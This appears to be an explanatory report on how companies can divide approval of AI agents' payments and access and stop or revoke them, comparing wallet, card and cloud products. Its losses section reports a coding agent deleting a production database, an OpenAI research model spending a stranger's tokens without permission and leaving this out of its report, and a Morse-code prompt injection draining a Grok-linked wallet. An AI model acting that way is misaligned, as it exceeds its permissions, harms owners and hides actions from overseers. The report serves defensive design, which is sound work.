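When a company buys a wallet for its agent, the supplier's software determines most of the ways money can leave it. The software controls who can sign, who can approve and who can change the rules. Suppliers' documentation describes in detail the arrangements customers could set up, but doesn't show which ones they use.

### Wallets

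Most wallets sold for agents keep the signing key away from the agent. The provider stores the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read, and the agent sends transactions to the enclave for signing. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes such a wallet from the exchange Coinbase. The owner sets a maximum for each transaction and each session, and the agent spends within those limits without asking for approval. Reppel and Nickerson present this as an advantage because an agent that finds a better investment at 3 a.m. can move the money immediately. They mention no way to require several approvers, although Coinbase's wallet for institutions has one, according to the company's *Consensus for Web3 Wallet*. MetaMask also offers agents an enclave wallet, but owners who want to control the key locally can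 supply their own recovery phrase instead.

An enclave prevents a thief from copying the signing key, but the agent still needs another credential to request signatures. A thief who steals that credential can request the same signatures, so security depends heavily on the rules for what the enclave will sign.

Turnkey's *Agentic Wallets* gives sample rules for a trading agent:

- The agent may sign transactions from its own wallet.
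- The agent may send transactions to one named exchange contract.
- The agent may not take part in any transaction above 0.5 ether.
- A transaction above 0.1 ether may go ahead if the agent and a named person both approve it.

A company that copied all four rules would probably get less protection than it expected. Turnkey permits a transaction if at least one rule allows it and no rule forbids it. The first rule lets the agent sign alone, so the agent could send 0.4 ether to a stranger without the named person's approval. To fix this, the company would have to restrict the first rule to small amounts and approved destinations.

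The sample limits also count only ether. A stablecoin payment normally moves no ether, so the supplier agent could send $40,000 in stablecoins without reaching either limit. Turnkey supports rules based on the details of such payments, but the samples don't include one.

Privy's *Treasury wallets setup* comes closer to dividing control among people. A key on the company's server makes small payments automatically, for example up to 1,000 USDC each. Larger payments and changes to the rules need approval from a group of administrators, such as any two of three. The server's key does not count toward the two approvals. Privy offers manual approvals only to enterprise customers, who have to request access.

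Other products give the agent its own key with narrower powers, often called a session key if it expires after a short time. Crossmint's *Authorize agent* explains how a wallet's user approves such a key with a one-time code sent by email, and can later revoke it. Only one person has to approve. If a developer uses the same key for many customers, anyone who steals it can sign for every wallet that has accepted it. The supplier agent reads the company's mailbox, so if the emailed code arrived there, a compromised agent might be able to help an attacker authorise another key.

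A smart account is a wallet controlled by a program on the blockchain, which enforces the wallet's rules no matter what software prepares a transaction. Safe's *Agent with spending limit* describes how owners can give an agent an allowance to spend without further signatures. For other payments, Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends requiring signatures from two of three, three of five or five of seven signers, with the agent as one of the signers. If the agent signs, one, two or four people must also sign, respectively.

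Safe argues that nobody can compromise such an account by persuading the agent to propose a malicious transaction, but this is true only if the human signers notice that the transaction is malicious. Bybit's signers did not notice theirs. Another of Safe's examples, the *Multi-Agent Setup*, gives keys to two agents and two people and lets any two sign. The two agents can then make a payment without either person's approval, and if they use the same model, one false invoice might deceive both.

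Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, launched its Agent Stack in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), an agent can read balances and draft transactions alone, but a person has to confirm sensitive actions on a Ledger device. Ledger's current tools include Agent Intent, which lets a remote agent queue requests for its owner, the only approver, to review later. For several approvers, Ledger's *Building agent workflows* recommends that the agent only propose transactions from a Safe account whose owners each have a Ledger device. The agent has no key to the account, so a three-of-five threshold requires three people to approve if five different people have the devices.

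Ledger's tool for large institutions can let an AI agent approve requests without a person pressing a button on a device. Ledger's *Develop with AI* describes the tool's main use as running an agent that has its own operator credentials, submits requests and completes approvals under rules set by administrators. Because the agent can approve with a key stored on its machine, a company that uses the tool has to check which of the approvals in its records came from people.

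Google previewed Multi-Party Compute in October 2026 and plans to launch it in early 2027. Chowdhary (2026), in *Google Previews Multi-Party Compute, a Key-Splitting Crypto Custody System for Banks*, reports that a bank could keep one share of a key on its own hardware, one in Google's cloud and one with a rival cloud provider, and require two of the three to sign. The system protects against a break-in at one location, but if the same administrator manages the bank's hardware and its accounts with both cloud providers, that person might be able to use all three shares, as at Multichain.

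### Payment mandates and card tokens

Many agents pay by card instead of from a blockchain wallet. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, gives merchants and banks evidence of what a customer authorised an agent to buy. The evidence is a record, called a mandate, that the customer signs with a key on their own device. A separate company, such as a digital wallet provider, keeps the card details, so the shopping agent does not need them.

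If the customer is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and the customer then signs that exact cart. If the customer will be away, they sign instructions beforehand, such as "buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 when they go on sale". The agent can then buy anything that fits the instructions. The card network and the customer's bank also receive a record showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

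Google designed these mandates around one customer's signature. A company could require two managers to agree before its device signs, but the merchant would see only one signature, so it could not check that both had agreed.

Mastercard and Visa both announced payment tokens for agents in April 2025. Each token substitutes for a card number and is tied to a particular agent, and the card network keeps the link to the real card. The cardholder sets conditions such as a spending limit. A thief who copies the token should not be able to use it like an ordinary card number, and the bank can cancel the token without replacing the card. Cardholders can also dispute many card payments, which they can't do with stablecoin payments.

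In Ledger's example, an agent finds a flight for under $300 and drafts the payment through a system Ledger calls "Mastercard VI", and the cardholder confirms the exact charge on a hardware device. The device makes the approval harder to forge, but the cardholder is again the only approver. For payments that need two people, a company can more easily use its bank's maker-and-checker system.

### Accounts and code

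Services that protect accounts also use a mix of single and multiple approvers. In March 2026, IBM, the login company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes physical security keys, announced a joint design for approving agents' actions. According to the news site Claw Times, IBM's software runs the agent, and when the agent attempts something risky, Auth0 sends a request to a designated person, who approves it by tapping a YubiKey. Sending the request separately makes it harder for a compromised agent to approve its own action. The design as announced has only one approver for each action.

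Other tools require approval even less often. Ledger's *Security key* describes agents that can use a login session a person has opened but cannot open a new one. Once the person approves the session, the agent can do anything the session permits.

Turnkey's *Programmable credential access* describes how a person can approve each secret that an agent requests. If the agent keeps making the same request, the person can let it obtain that kind of secret without asking. In another example, two agents have to approve the release of card details. Once an agent receives a password or card number, the approval rule does not control how the agent uses it.

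Amazon's cloud service, AWS, introduced multi-party approval in 2025. A company appoints a team and chooses how many members must approve a protected operation. AWS blocks the operation until they do, so an agent with an administrator's credentials cannot simply skip the approvers. The feature covers only operations that Amazon has selected, starting with access to protected backups. It could help a company recover after an agent deletes its data, but the company cannot apply it to every action the agent takes.

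The owners of a GitHub repository can require several people to approve a change before it is merged, but they can require only one approval for a software release. They can name up to six people or teams as "required reviewers", and GitHub withholds the credentials needed for the release until one of them approves. Naming six people therefore creates a one-of-six rule, which is easily mistaken for a quorum and gives a thief more accounts to target. By default, administrators can also bypass the reviewers.

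| System | Who holds the credential | What the agent can do alone | Who approves the rest | Can the company require several people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's agent wallet | Coinbase | Spend within its limits | Nobody | No option described |
| Turnkey | Turnkey's enclave | Whatever the rules allow | People or other agents | Yes |
| Privy | Privy | Make small payments through a server's key | Administrators | Yes |
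| Crossmint | The developer's server holds the agent's key | Spend within its limits | The wallet's user | No option described |
| Safe accounts | Each signer | Spend an allowance | Other signers, including agents if they have keys | Yes |
| Ledger's Agent Intent | The user's device | Propose actions | The user | No |
| Ledger's multisig tool | Each owner's device | Propose transactions | The owners | Yes |
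| Agent Payments Protocol | A credentials provider | Buy what fits a signed mandate | The customer | Not in the mandate itself |
| Card networks' agent tokens | The agent's platform holds the token | Pay within its conditions | The cardholder | Not in the token itself |
| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico | Depends on the connected service | Routine tasks | One designated person | No option described |
| AWS multi-party approval | AWS controls access | Anything its permissions allow outside the protected list | The approval team | Yes |
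| GitHub releases | GitHub | Prepare the release | One reviewer | No, but merging can require several |

Nobody appears to have measured how many agents have several human custodians or approvers. Safe Foundation's *The new AI agent economy will run on smart accounts* reports that services on one agent network made over 4% of Safe transactions on Gnosis Chain, a blockchain related to Ethereum. That figure doesn't measure how many people control the accounts. Algithami compares more than 20 systems by features such as who holds the keys, but doesn't measure how many customers use each arrangement.

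Public blockchain records would not show how common custody by several people is, either. Researchers could count the keys on each multisig account, but they usually could not tell which accounts belonged to agents or whether one person held several keys. Such custody is probably uncommon, given how many organisations in the earlier survey run agents on shared API keys, but the survey did not ask about it directly.

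### How much time approval takes

The main objection to requiring several approvers is that it defeats the purpose of automation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day, and two people each spend 30 seconds on every payment:

1,000 × 2 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or about 16.7 hours

Two full-time employees would do little besides approve payments. Payments would also have to wait for any approver who was asleep or in a meeting, and Safe estimates that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours.

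Companies can avoid most of this by requiring approval only for the largest payments. If the largest 1% need two approvers, the time falls to 10 × 2 × 30 seconds, or 10 minutes a day. A much more careful review would then be practical too. If each approver spent 10 minutes independently checking the supplier's details, the 10 payments would take 3 hours and 20 minutes in total, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

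The best cutoff depends on how many bad payments the approvers catch. Let *t* be the cost of one person's review, *q* the chance that a payment is bad, and *c* the share of bad payments that a person refuses. If a bad payment loses its full value and an approver's refusal stops it, the first approver is worth the cost for payments larger than

*t* ÷ (*q* × *c*)

A second approver helps only with bad payments that the first one missed. If they judge independently, the second is worth the cost for payments larger than

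*t* ÷ (*q* × *c* × (1 − *c*))

Suppose a 30-second review costs $0.50, one payment in 10,000 is bad, and each approver refuses 45% of bad payments, as people did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment when they saw only a short description. The first approver is then worth paying for on payments above about $11,100, and the second on payments above about $20,200. These cutoffs ignore delays and good payments wrongly refused. They also assume large and small payments are equally likely to be bad, although thieves may prefer large ones.

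A limit on the size of each automatic payment does not protect against many small harmful payments. Under Privy's example limit of 1,000 USDC, an agent making 1,000 payments a day could send $1 million a day without a person's approval. A compromised agent might make far more payments than usual, so the company also has to limit the total.

Suppose the agent's wallet holds $5 million, and the agent normally makes 990 payments a day averaging $200, for a total of $198,000. The table shows how much a thief who controls the agent could send to new payees before the company notices.

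| Limits on payments without approval | Most lost in one day | Most lost in three days |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per payment | $5 million | $5 million |
| The same, with a total of $250,000 a day | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| The same, with a total of $5,000 a day to new payees | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The last limit helps most because legitimate payments usually go to known suppliers. It would not stop a thief who controlled one of those suppliers or could change a known supplier's bank details without approval.

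If the $250,000 daily limit resets at midnight, a thief could spend it just before midnight and again just after. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The limit should also cover all the agent's ways to pay, since separate $250,000 limits on its wallet and card would allow $500,000 a day. Running ten agents with separate limits creates the same problem.

Cumulative limits can also block legitimate payments if a thief or a software error uses up the day's limit. If this happens often, staff will probably raise the limit, so control over the rules is as important as control over payments.

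Dfns, which provides wallet software, applies a change to a quorum (the number of approvals required) immediately, even to requests already waiting for approval. If a payment has two of the three approvals it needs and an administrator lowers the quorum to two, the payment can go ahead at once. The first two people may have approved it because they expected a third to check the invoice. Lowering a quorum should therefore require at least as many approvals as the payments it could release needed before the change.

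At Turnkey, a quorum of root users (the organisation's highest-level administrators) can override any rule, including one that forbids a transaction. If that quorum is one person, that person can make any payment the wallet can sign. Requiring two people to approve each rule change would take two and a half hours of their combined time a month, assuming five changes and 15 minutes per person for each.

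Companies also have to check how their software counts approvals. Ripple's *Manage intents and approvals* says that a user who submits a request counts as its first approver, so a two-approval rule needs only one other person. By default, Dfns does not let the person who starts a request approve it, so the same rule needs two others.

Stricter approval rules can make it impossible to get a request approved. According to Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*, its accounts for organisations reject a rule if the only possible approver is also the person making the requests, since members can't approve their own. But Kraken does not yet run a similar check when an organisation removes a member, so a removal could leave too few approvers.

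The size of a payment is not always a good measure of risk. The transaction that gave attackers control of Bybit's wallet moved no money itself, and an agent can delete a database without spending anything. Companies therefore need to require approval for dangerous actions, such as adding a payee, granting a permission or deleting data, as well as for large payments.

### Losses caused by agents

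In 2026, agents with money or broad access caused several documented losses. Nobody had to approve the harmful action in the cases below, so these cases are better evidence for requiring one approver than for adding a second.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a software developer who writes as pashpashpash describes giving an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and letting it spend the money as it liked. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent started buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens at a time and giving them to people who asked for money on X.

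A software error forced the agent to start a new session, with no record of the tokens it already owned. It bought about $300 worth to give to a stranger, checked its balance and found 52 million tokens. It mistook them all for the new purchase and sent them. They were worth about $450,000 at the market price, although selling so many at once would probably have brought in less.

One approver who saw the value would probably have stopped this transfer, and a second would have added little. A $1,000 limit could have stopped it without human approval if the wallet had a reliable price for the token. Someone approving dozens of $300 gifts a day might have missed the difference if the screen showed only the number of tokens.

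In May 2026, an attacker took tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker used a Morse code message to get Grok and Bankrbot, an agent that carries out transactions, to send the tokens. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had also given the wallet a digital collectible that helped unlock its transfer tools. Bankr later said that about 80% of the money had been returned.

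Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account on X controlled it entirely. If xAI had appointed someone to approve every transfer, that person would probably have refused this one, since nobody at the company had planned it. A stranger could also use the collectible to change the wallet's permissions without the owner's consent. Requiring the owner's approval for new permissions might have stopped the attack before anyone had to decide whether to approve the payment.

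In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor, had found an access token for the hosting company Railway. PocketOS had not realised that the token permitted such deletions. The outage lasted 30 hours. OECD reports significant data loss, but *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says the data was eventually recovered.

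A second person could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database if Railway had required their approval. An approval prompt in Cursor would have been weaker protection, because the agent had a token that worked outside Cursor and because people often approve dangerous commands. Even two independent approvers would probably have approved the deletion if they had been no more careful than Anthropic's testers. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor's controls, Railway's broad token permissions and the backup arrangements. A narrower token, or a backup that the token could not delete, would have limited the damage without relying on anyone's attention.

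An agent can also use a credential that nobody gave it. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a trading app running on a test version of Ethereum, where tokens have little real-world value. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model had no permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and used it to pay the fees.

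Dividing custody of OpenAI's own credentials would not have prevented this spending, because the wallet belonged to someone else. OpenAI later blocked internet access during similar tests and expanded its monitoring. The model had left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI did not discover it until 25 September, 91 days later. An approver who relied on that report would not have known there was a payment to review.

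## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its credentials

A company that requires three of its five managers to give an agent access to money should usually let any one of them take that access away. A wrong payment can be permanent, whereas an unnecessary stop normally causes some delay and takes up staff time. Stopping is also more urgent than starting, because the agent can keep paying a thief while one manager looks for a second.

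### How many people should have to agree

Letting any manager stop the agent leads to more false alarms. Suppose each of the five independently has a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake in a given month. The chance of at least one false stop that month is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Over a year, it is about 45%. Requiring two managers would nearly eliminate false stops but slow real ones. The table assumes that each manager has a 50% chance of answering an alert within five minutes at night.

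| Managers needed | False stop in a month | Enough managers answer within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 4.9% | 96.9% |
| Two of five | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 50% |

The false-stop figures for two and three managers are probably too low, since one misleading alert could fool several people at once.

The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. If a false stop costs $2,000, the one-person rule costs an average of 5 × 1% × $2,000, or $100 a month. If a compromised agent spends $500 a minute and finding a second manager takes another 20 minutes, the two-person rule costs an extra $10,000 per attack. The one-person rule is cheaper if the company expects an attack more than once every 100 months, or about eight years. If the agent ran a production line and a false stop cost $200,000, the rules would break even at one attack a month, and requiring two people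 would make more sense.

A dishonest manager, or a thief with one manager's phone, could also stop the agent repeatedly. This could disrupt payments but would not let either of them steal money. The company can limit the disruption by recording who triggers each stop and letting the other managers withdraw that person's right to stop the agent.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop an AI model mid-task. Constantin's *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) describes this as one of seven rules for companies that run AI models. Nadella wants companies to treat advanced models as potential insider threats, and Free Press Journal's *Assume AI Models Are Compromised* reports that he also called for tamper-proof activity logs and independent audits. Letting one person stop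 the model fits the one-of-five rule better than it fits a quorum.

### Who may restart the agent

Restarting an agent restores its power, so a restart should need as many approvals as the original grant. If one manager could restart it alone, anyone who stole that manager's phone could undo a stop ordered by the others. A stop that ends automatically after a day has a similar weakness, because an attacker only has to wait.

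The drawback is that an agent stopped by mistake stays stopped until three managers are available. A company could let two managers restart the agent with a small spending limit, such as $5,000 a day to known suppliers, until a third agrees to restore its full powers.

Before restarting the agent, the managers should replace any credential an attacker could have copied and check that the restart does not reset the agent's limits. Suppose an agent has spent $180,000 of its $250,000 daily limit when someone stops it, and staff restore a copy from the night before. If the agent kept its own record of spending, the restored copy could spend another $250,000, bringing the day's total to $430,000.

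*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes treating a restored copy as a new agent, even if its code is identical to the old one. The copy needs fresh authorisation, and a ledger outside the agent still counts the money already spent. When a copy that was offline during a revocation next tries to act, the system checks every agent it descends from and refuses the request if any has lost its authority. The prototype made the intended decision in all 32 prepared cases, but it has not been tested with a real company's full set of services.

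### Stops that interrupt a task

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose the supplier agent is stopped after paying 120 of 200 invoices, averaging $200 each. If it restarts the batch from the beginning, it will pay $24,000 twice. An agent stopped after deleting old supplier records but before writing the new ones could leave the company with neither.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop and approval controls in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. Two of the frameworks, the Python and JavaScript versions of the same design, could repeat an action when the agent resumed. If that action is a payment, the bank can prevent a double payment by accepting each payment's unique identifier only once.

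A company can also provide an ordinary stop, which lets the agent finish its current step, and an emergency stop, which blocks everything immediately. After either one, the company might still allow the agent a short list of closing actions, such as cancelling an order that has not shipped. A compromised agent could misuse these actions, so the list should not include payments.

Even an emergency stop may not take effect immediately. Khan found that in all six frameworks, an action already under way could finish after the framework had reported the cancellation. In the five that could pause an agent for approval, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. The tests used small programs designed to expose these faults, so they do not measure how often the faults occur in ordinary use.

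Work that the agent has handed to other systems can also continue after the agent is stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that reserves something with a provider and queues a message before its owner stops it. The owner receives confirmation that the task was cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, and another program can still use it to complete the reservation. Cancelling a task through MCP or A2A (a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another) is only a request and does not prove that the work has stopped.

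Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the authority behind a task and then having every service that could carry it out block further actions under that authority. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action still went through when the task was only cancelled, or when the authority was withdrawn but the service did not block the action. Withdrawing the authority and blocking the action at the service stopped it. Their method reports the result as unknown if any service fails to answer, since a timeout does not show that an agent has stopped.

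### How long tokens keep working

How quickly a bearer token stops working depends on how services check it. Some services check every token with the issuer, so they can refuse a revoked one at the next request. Others check only the token's signature and expiry date. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens entirely offline. They generally prefer online checks despite the added delay, because a user can then stop a whole group of agents by revoking the coordinating agent's permission.

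OAuth has a standard way to ask an issuer to revoke a token, but each request is for one token, so others that the agent obtained with it may remain valid. Services that keep a copy of an earlier permission check may also rely on the old result for a time after the change.

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework addresses the delay by letting one service send others a signed notice, for example that a login session has ended. Ganesan's design uses these notices to destroy an agent's keys when the company's login provider revokes the agent's access. But a service can acknowledge a notice without acting on it.

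*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that an agent's calls can still take effect after a revocation notice has been received. The test ran on 16 cloud machines and used eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing on its requests. Two receivers collected revocation notices, and each forwarded them to four of the gateways. When the researchers blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways, both receivers still stored the notice and reported success, but 112 of 225 test calls took effect in each of 30 rounds on two separate sets of machines. No test calls took effect when the path was open.

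The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four cut-off gateways, so the failure rate of almost 50% does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The important finding is that the sender could see no sign of a problem. A company should therefore treat a token as revoked only after every gateway has confirmed the change and a test request has failed.

### Credentials that need constant renewal

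Another approach is to make credentials stop working unless the agent keeps receiving fresh permission. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies this to agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. Each sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat when it proves its identity to a service, and the service rejects any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old. The service needs only a clock and the parent's public key to check a heartbeat, so it doesn't have to connect to a central authority.

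If someone shuts down the parent, the sub-agents lose access within

30 seconds + 10 seconds + any clock error

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings and 7.8 seconds with faster settings, which had a limit of 8 seconds. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest level lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit, so a company should leave some margin.

Deochake also ran a test with five sub-agents based on the language model GPT-4o-mini and a limit of 20 seconds. After the parent stopped, the sub-agents made 48 more tool calls over 11.9 seconds. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens still had almost an hour left. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired. In another test, malicious instructions told a sub-agent to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying to act, but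 services refused all 10 of its attempts.

Heartbeats have two main weaknesses. First, a network fault can stop a legitimate agent, although in a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. Second, someone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing heartbeats. Services then need a message telling them to reject that key, so they lose the advantage of working offline.

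People, rather than a parent agent, could renew an agent's permission. Suppose any three of five managers must renew it every day. The agent would stop if nobody acted, but stopping it deliberately would take three managers. In general, blocking a *k*-of-*n* renewal takes *n* − *k* + 1 people, so the company would still need a separate way for one person to stop the agent. Absences would also cause unplanned stops. If each manager is independently unavailable 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failed renewal in a year is about 34%.

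### Agents authorised by more than one person

Revocation is more complicated when several people or agents have authorised the same agent. Suppose the accounts and purchasing departments both let a helper agent check suppliers' bank details. If accounts withdraws its permission, the helper should still be able to work for purchasing. If the helper had passed the permission from accounts to an agent at another company, that agent should lose it too.

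*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives a rule for deciding which agents to cut off when a delegation is withdrawn. It represents the delegations as a network and finds every agent with an unbroken chain back to a trusted starting point, first with the withdrawn delegation and then without it. The agents to revoke are those that had a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

The team compared this rule with common shortcuts, using records from test workflows. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it still had another valid authorisation. Revoking only within one organisation missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have extended to another organisation. VERA handled both sets of cases correctly.

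Software can fail to revoke an agent's authority when several permissions are withdrawn together. If accounts and purchasing both withdraw, software that checks each withdrawal separately will revoke nothing, because each time it counts the other permission as still supporting the helper. In simulated networks, this mistake left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of the cases sampled.

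For a network of 2,000 agents, VERA took about 2 milliseconds to work out which ones to revoke, and checking the proof took 0.46 seconds. The evaluation did not measure the time needed to notify other services of the revocations, which could be much longer.

VERA also treats authorisations as alternatives, so one is always enough. That is wrong for an agent that needs approval from two of three managers. If only two approved it and one withdraws, the agent should stop, but VERA would let it continue on the other's approval. The paper leaves *k*-of-*n* authority to future work.

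### Cards, mandates and changes of signer

Cancelling an agent's card token stops new purchases, but a merchant can often still collect a payment the bank has already authorised. A signed payment mandate can be harder to withdraw because the merchant may have a copy and not know the customer has changed their mind.

The company may also owe money for deals the agent makes after losing its authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound at common law to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith without notice of the revocation. If an agent that buys from suppliers orders $40,000 of goods an hour after a manager revokes its authority, a supplier who was not told may be able to insist on payment. Companies should therefore notify suppliers and merchants of a revocation as well as updating their own systems.

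When the members of a multisig account remove someone's key, they should add a replacement in the same transaction. Suppose one member of a three-of-five group leaves and the threshold stays at three. If each remaining member has a 5% chance of losing a key, the risk of lockout rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. If another member leaves, it rises to 14.3%.

Permissions granted with a key can outlast the key, as Binance found with the delegation on its wallet. The same problem affects systems that issue signed permissions to software. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) explains that replacing an issuer's key prevents anyone from creating new permissions with the old one. Withdrawing a permission before it expires requires a separate revocation notice, unless its lifetime is short enough that waiting is acceptable. A company that replaces a key should list the permissions granted with the old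 key and cancel each one.

### Refreshing shares after a holder leaves

In the earlier two-of-three example, the holders refreshed their shares by adding values from a random line through the origin. For higher thresholds, they use a random polynomial *g* of the same degree as the original, with *g*(0) = 0 so that the secret stays the same. Holder *i* adds *g*(*i*) to the old share.

No single holder should choose *g*, because that person could convert old shares into new ones. Each holder contributes a random polynomial, as in distributed key generation, except that its value at *x* = 0 must be zero, and *g* is the sum of these polynomials. If the holders in the example pick 3*x*, 6*x* and 13*x*, the sum is 22*x*, which equals, modulo 17, the 5*x* used earlier.

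If one holder dishonestly contributed 4 + 3*x*, the secret would change from 11 to 15 and the group could no longer sign. Feldman's check can catch this too, because each holder publishes a disguised version of their constant term, which must equal the disguised value of zero.

If the third holder leaves before the refresh, that person keeps the old share, 15, which does not work with the others' new shares. But if a backup of the first holder's laptop still has that holder's old share, 1, the departed holder can combine the two old shares to recover the secret, 11. The public key has not changed, so the recovered secret still works.

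Refreshing therefore protects the key only if fewer than *k* old shares from the same period survive. Nobody can prove that a holder deleted every copy, and automatic backups may keep shares that their owners have forgotten. Creating a new key and moving the money is safer after a hostile departure or when old copies might exist. A holder who misses the refresh is left with a useless share, so a refresh during the holiday season could bring the group closer to a lockout.

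### What slow revocation costs

If an agent spends money at a steady rate, the loss is

rate × (time to detect + time to revoke)

up to any limit on its spending. Suppose a compromised agent spends $500 a minute and the company notices after five minutes. It has already lost $2,500.

| What happens | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Revocation takes 10 seconds | About $2,600 |
| Access ends 40 seconds after the last heartbeat | About $2,800 |
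| Finding a second manager takes 20 minutes, then revocation takes 10 seconds | About $12,600 |
| Revocation misses half the gateways for an hour | About $17,500 |
| The agent's token works for another hour | $32,500 |
| A $1,000 daily cap blocks further spending | $1,000 |

The $1,000 daily cap helps most because it takes effect after two minutes, before anyone has noticed the problem. A cap this low is practical mainly for payments to new payees. It also resets every day, so it would allow $91,000 of losses over 91 days, which is how long OpenAI took to discover that its research model had spent a stranger's tokens.

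Once revocation takes less than a minute, faster detection is worth more than faster revocation. In this example, cutting revocation time from 40 seconds to 10 saves $250, while detecting the problem one minute earlier saves $500.

### Time locks and the right to cancel

A time lock, such as the one Drift removed five days before its loss, is useful only if someone has the right to cancel the pending action. One person should usually be able to cancel it alone, as with stopping an agent, because the managers can approve the action again later.

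Delays would make many routine payments too slow, but they suit changes that give someone more power, such as adding a payee or raising a limit. Changes that reduce power should take effect immediately. If removing a stolen key took 48 hours, the thief could use it for two days after the company noticed the theft.

A dishonest manager could use the right to cancel to stop every payment, as well as the change that would remove that manager. The company can prevent this by not letting managers cancel their own removal when the other four approve it. An attacker might also start a harmful change on a Friday night or hide it among dozens of harmless ones, so the account should send an alert for each pending change to people outside the group that approved it.

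A company that shares control of a wallet with an outside provider needs a way to get its money out if the provider disappears or refuses to sign. IPTF suggests a time-locked exit or a transaction signed in advance. But if the exit needs only the company's approval, an attacker who controls the company's side can start it too.

### Emergency access when holders are absent

Emergency access can prevent a lockout like the one caused by the cryptologists' lost election key, but it also gives attackers another way in. The percentages in the table are again based on a 5% chance that a thief gets each key.

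| Arrangement for a three-of-five group | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Keep a spare copy of each share in a safe | Anyone who can open the safe can get all the shares |
| Give a deputy a sixth key | The risk of theft rises from 0.12% to 0.22% |
| Lower the threshold to two after 30 days without activity | The risk of theft rises to 2.3% once the threshold drops |
| Let one holder take control after seven days unless another objects | A thief can succeed if nobody is watching, and a dishonest holder can object every time |
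| Sign a transaction in advance that moves the money to a reserve account | Anyone with a copy can trigger it, and a later change to the account may make it invalid |

The safe is the weakest of these options if it holds every share, but the group can fix that by dividing the copies between safes that different people control. Appointing a deputy adds little risk and also helps with ordinary absences, so it is a sensible default for a group that can find another trustworthy person.

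Emergency access does not need to include every power the full group has. Two remaining managers might be able to stop the agent and move its money to the company's reserve account, but not pay anyone else. A thief with two keys could then interrupt the business but not take the money, unless they could also change or control the reserve account.
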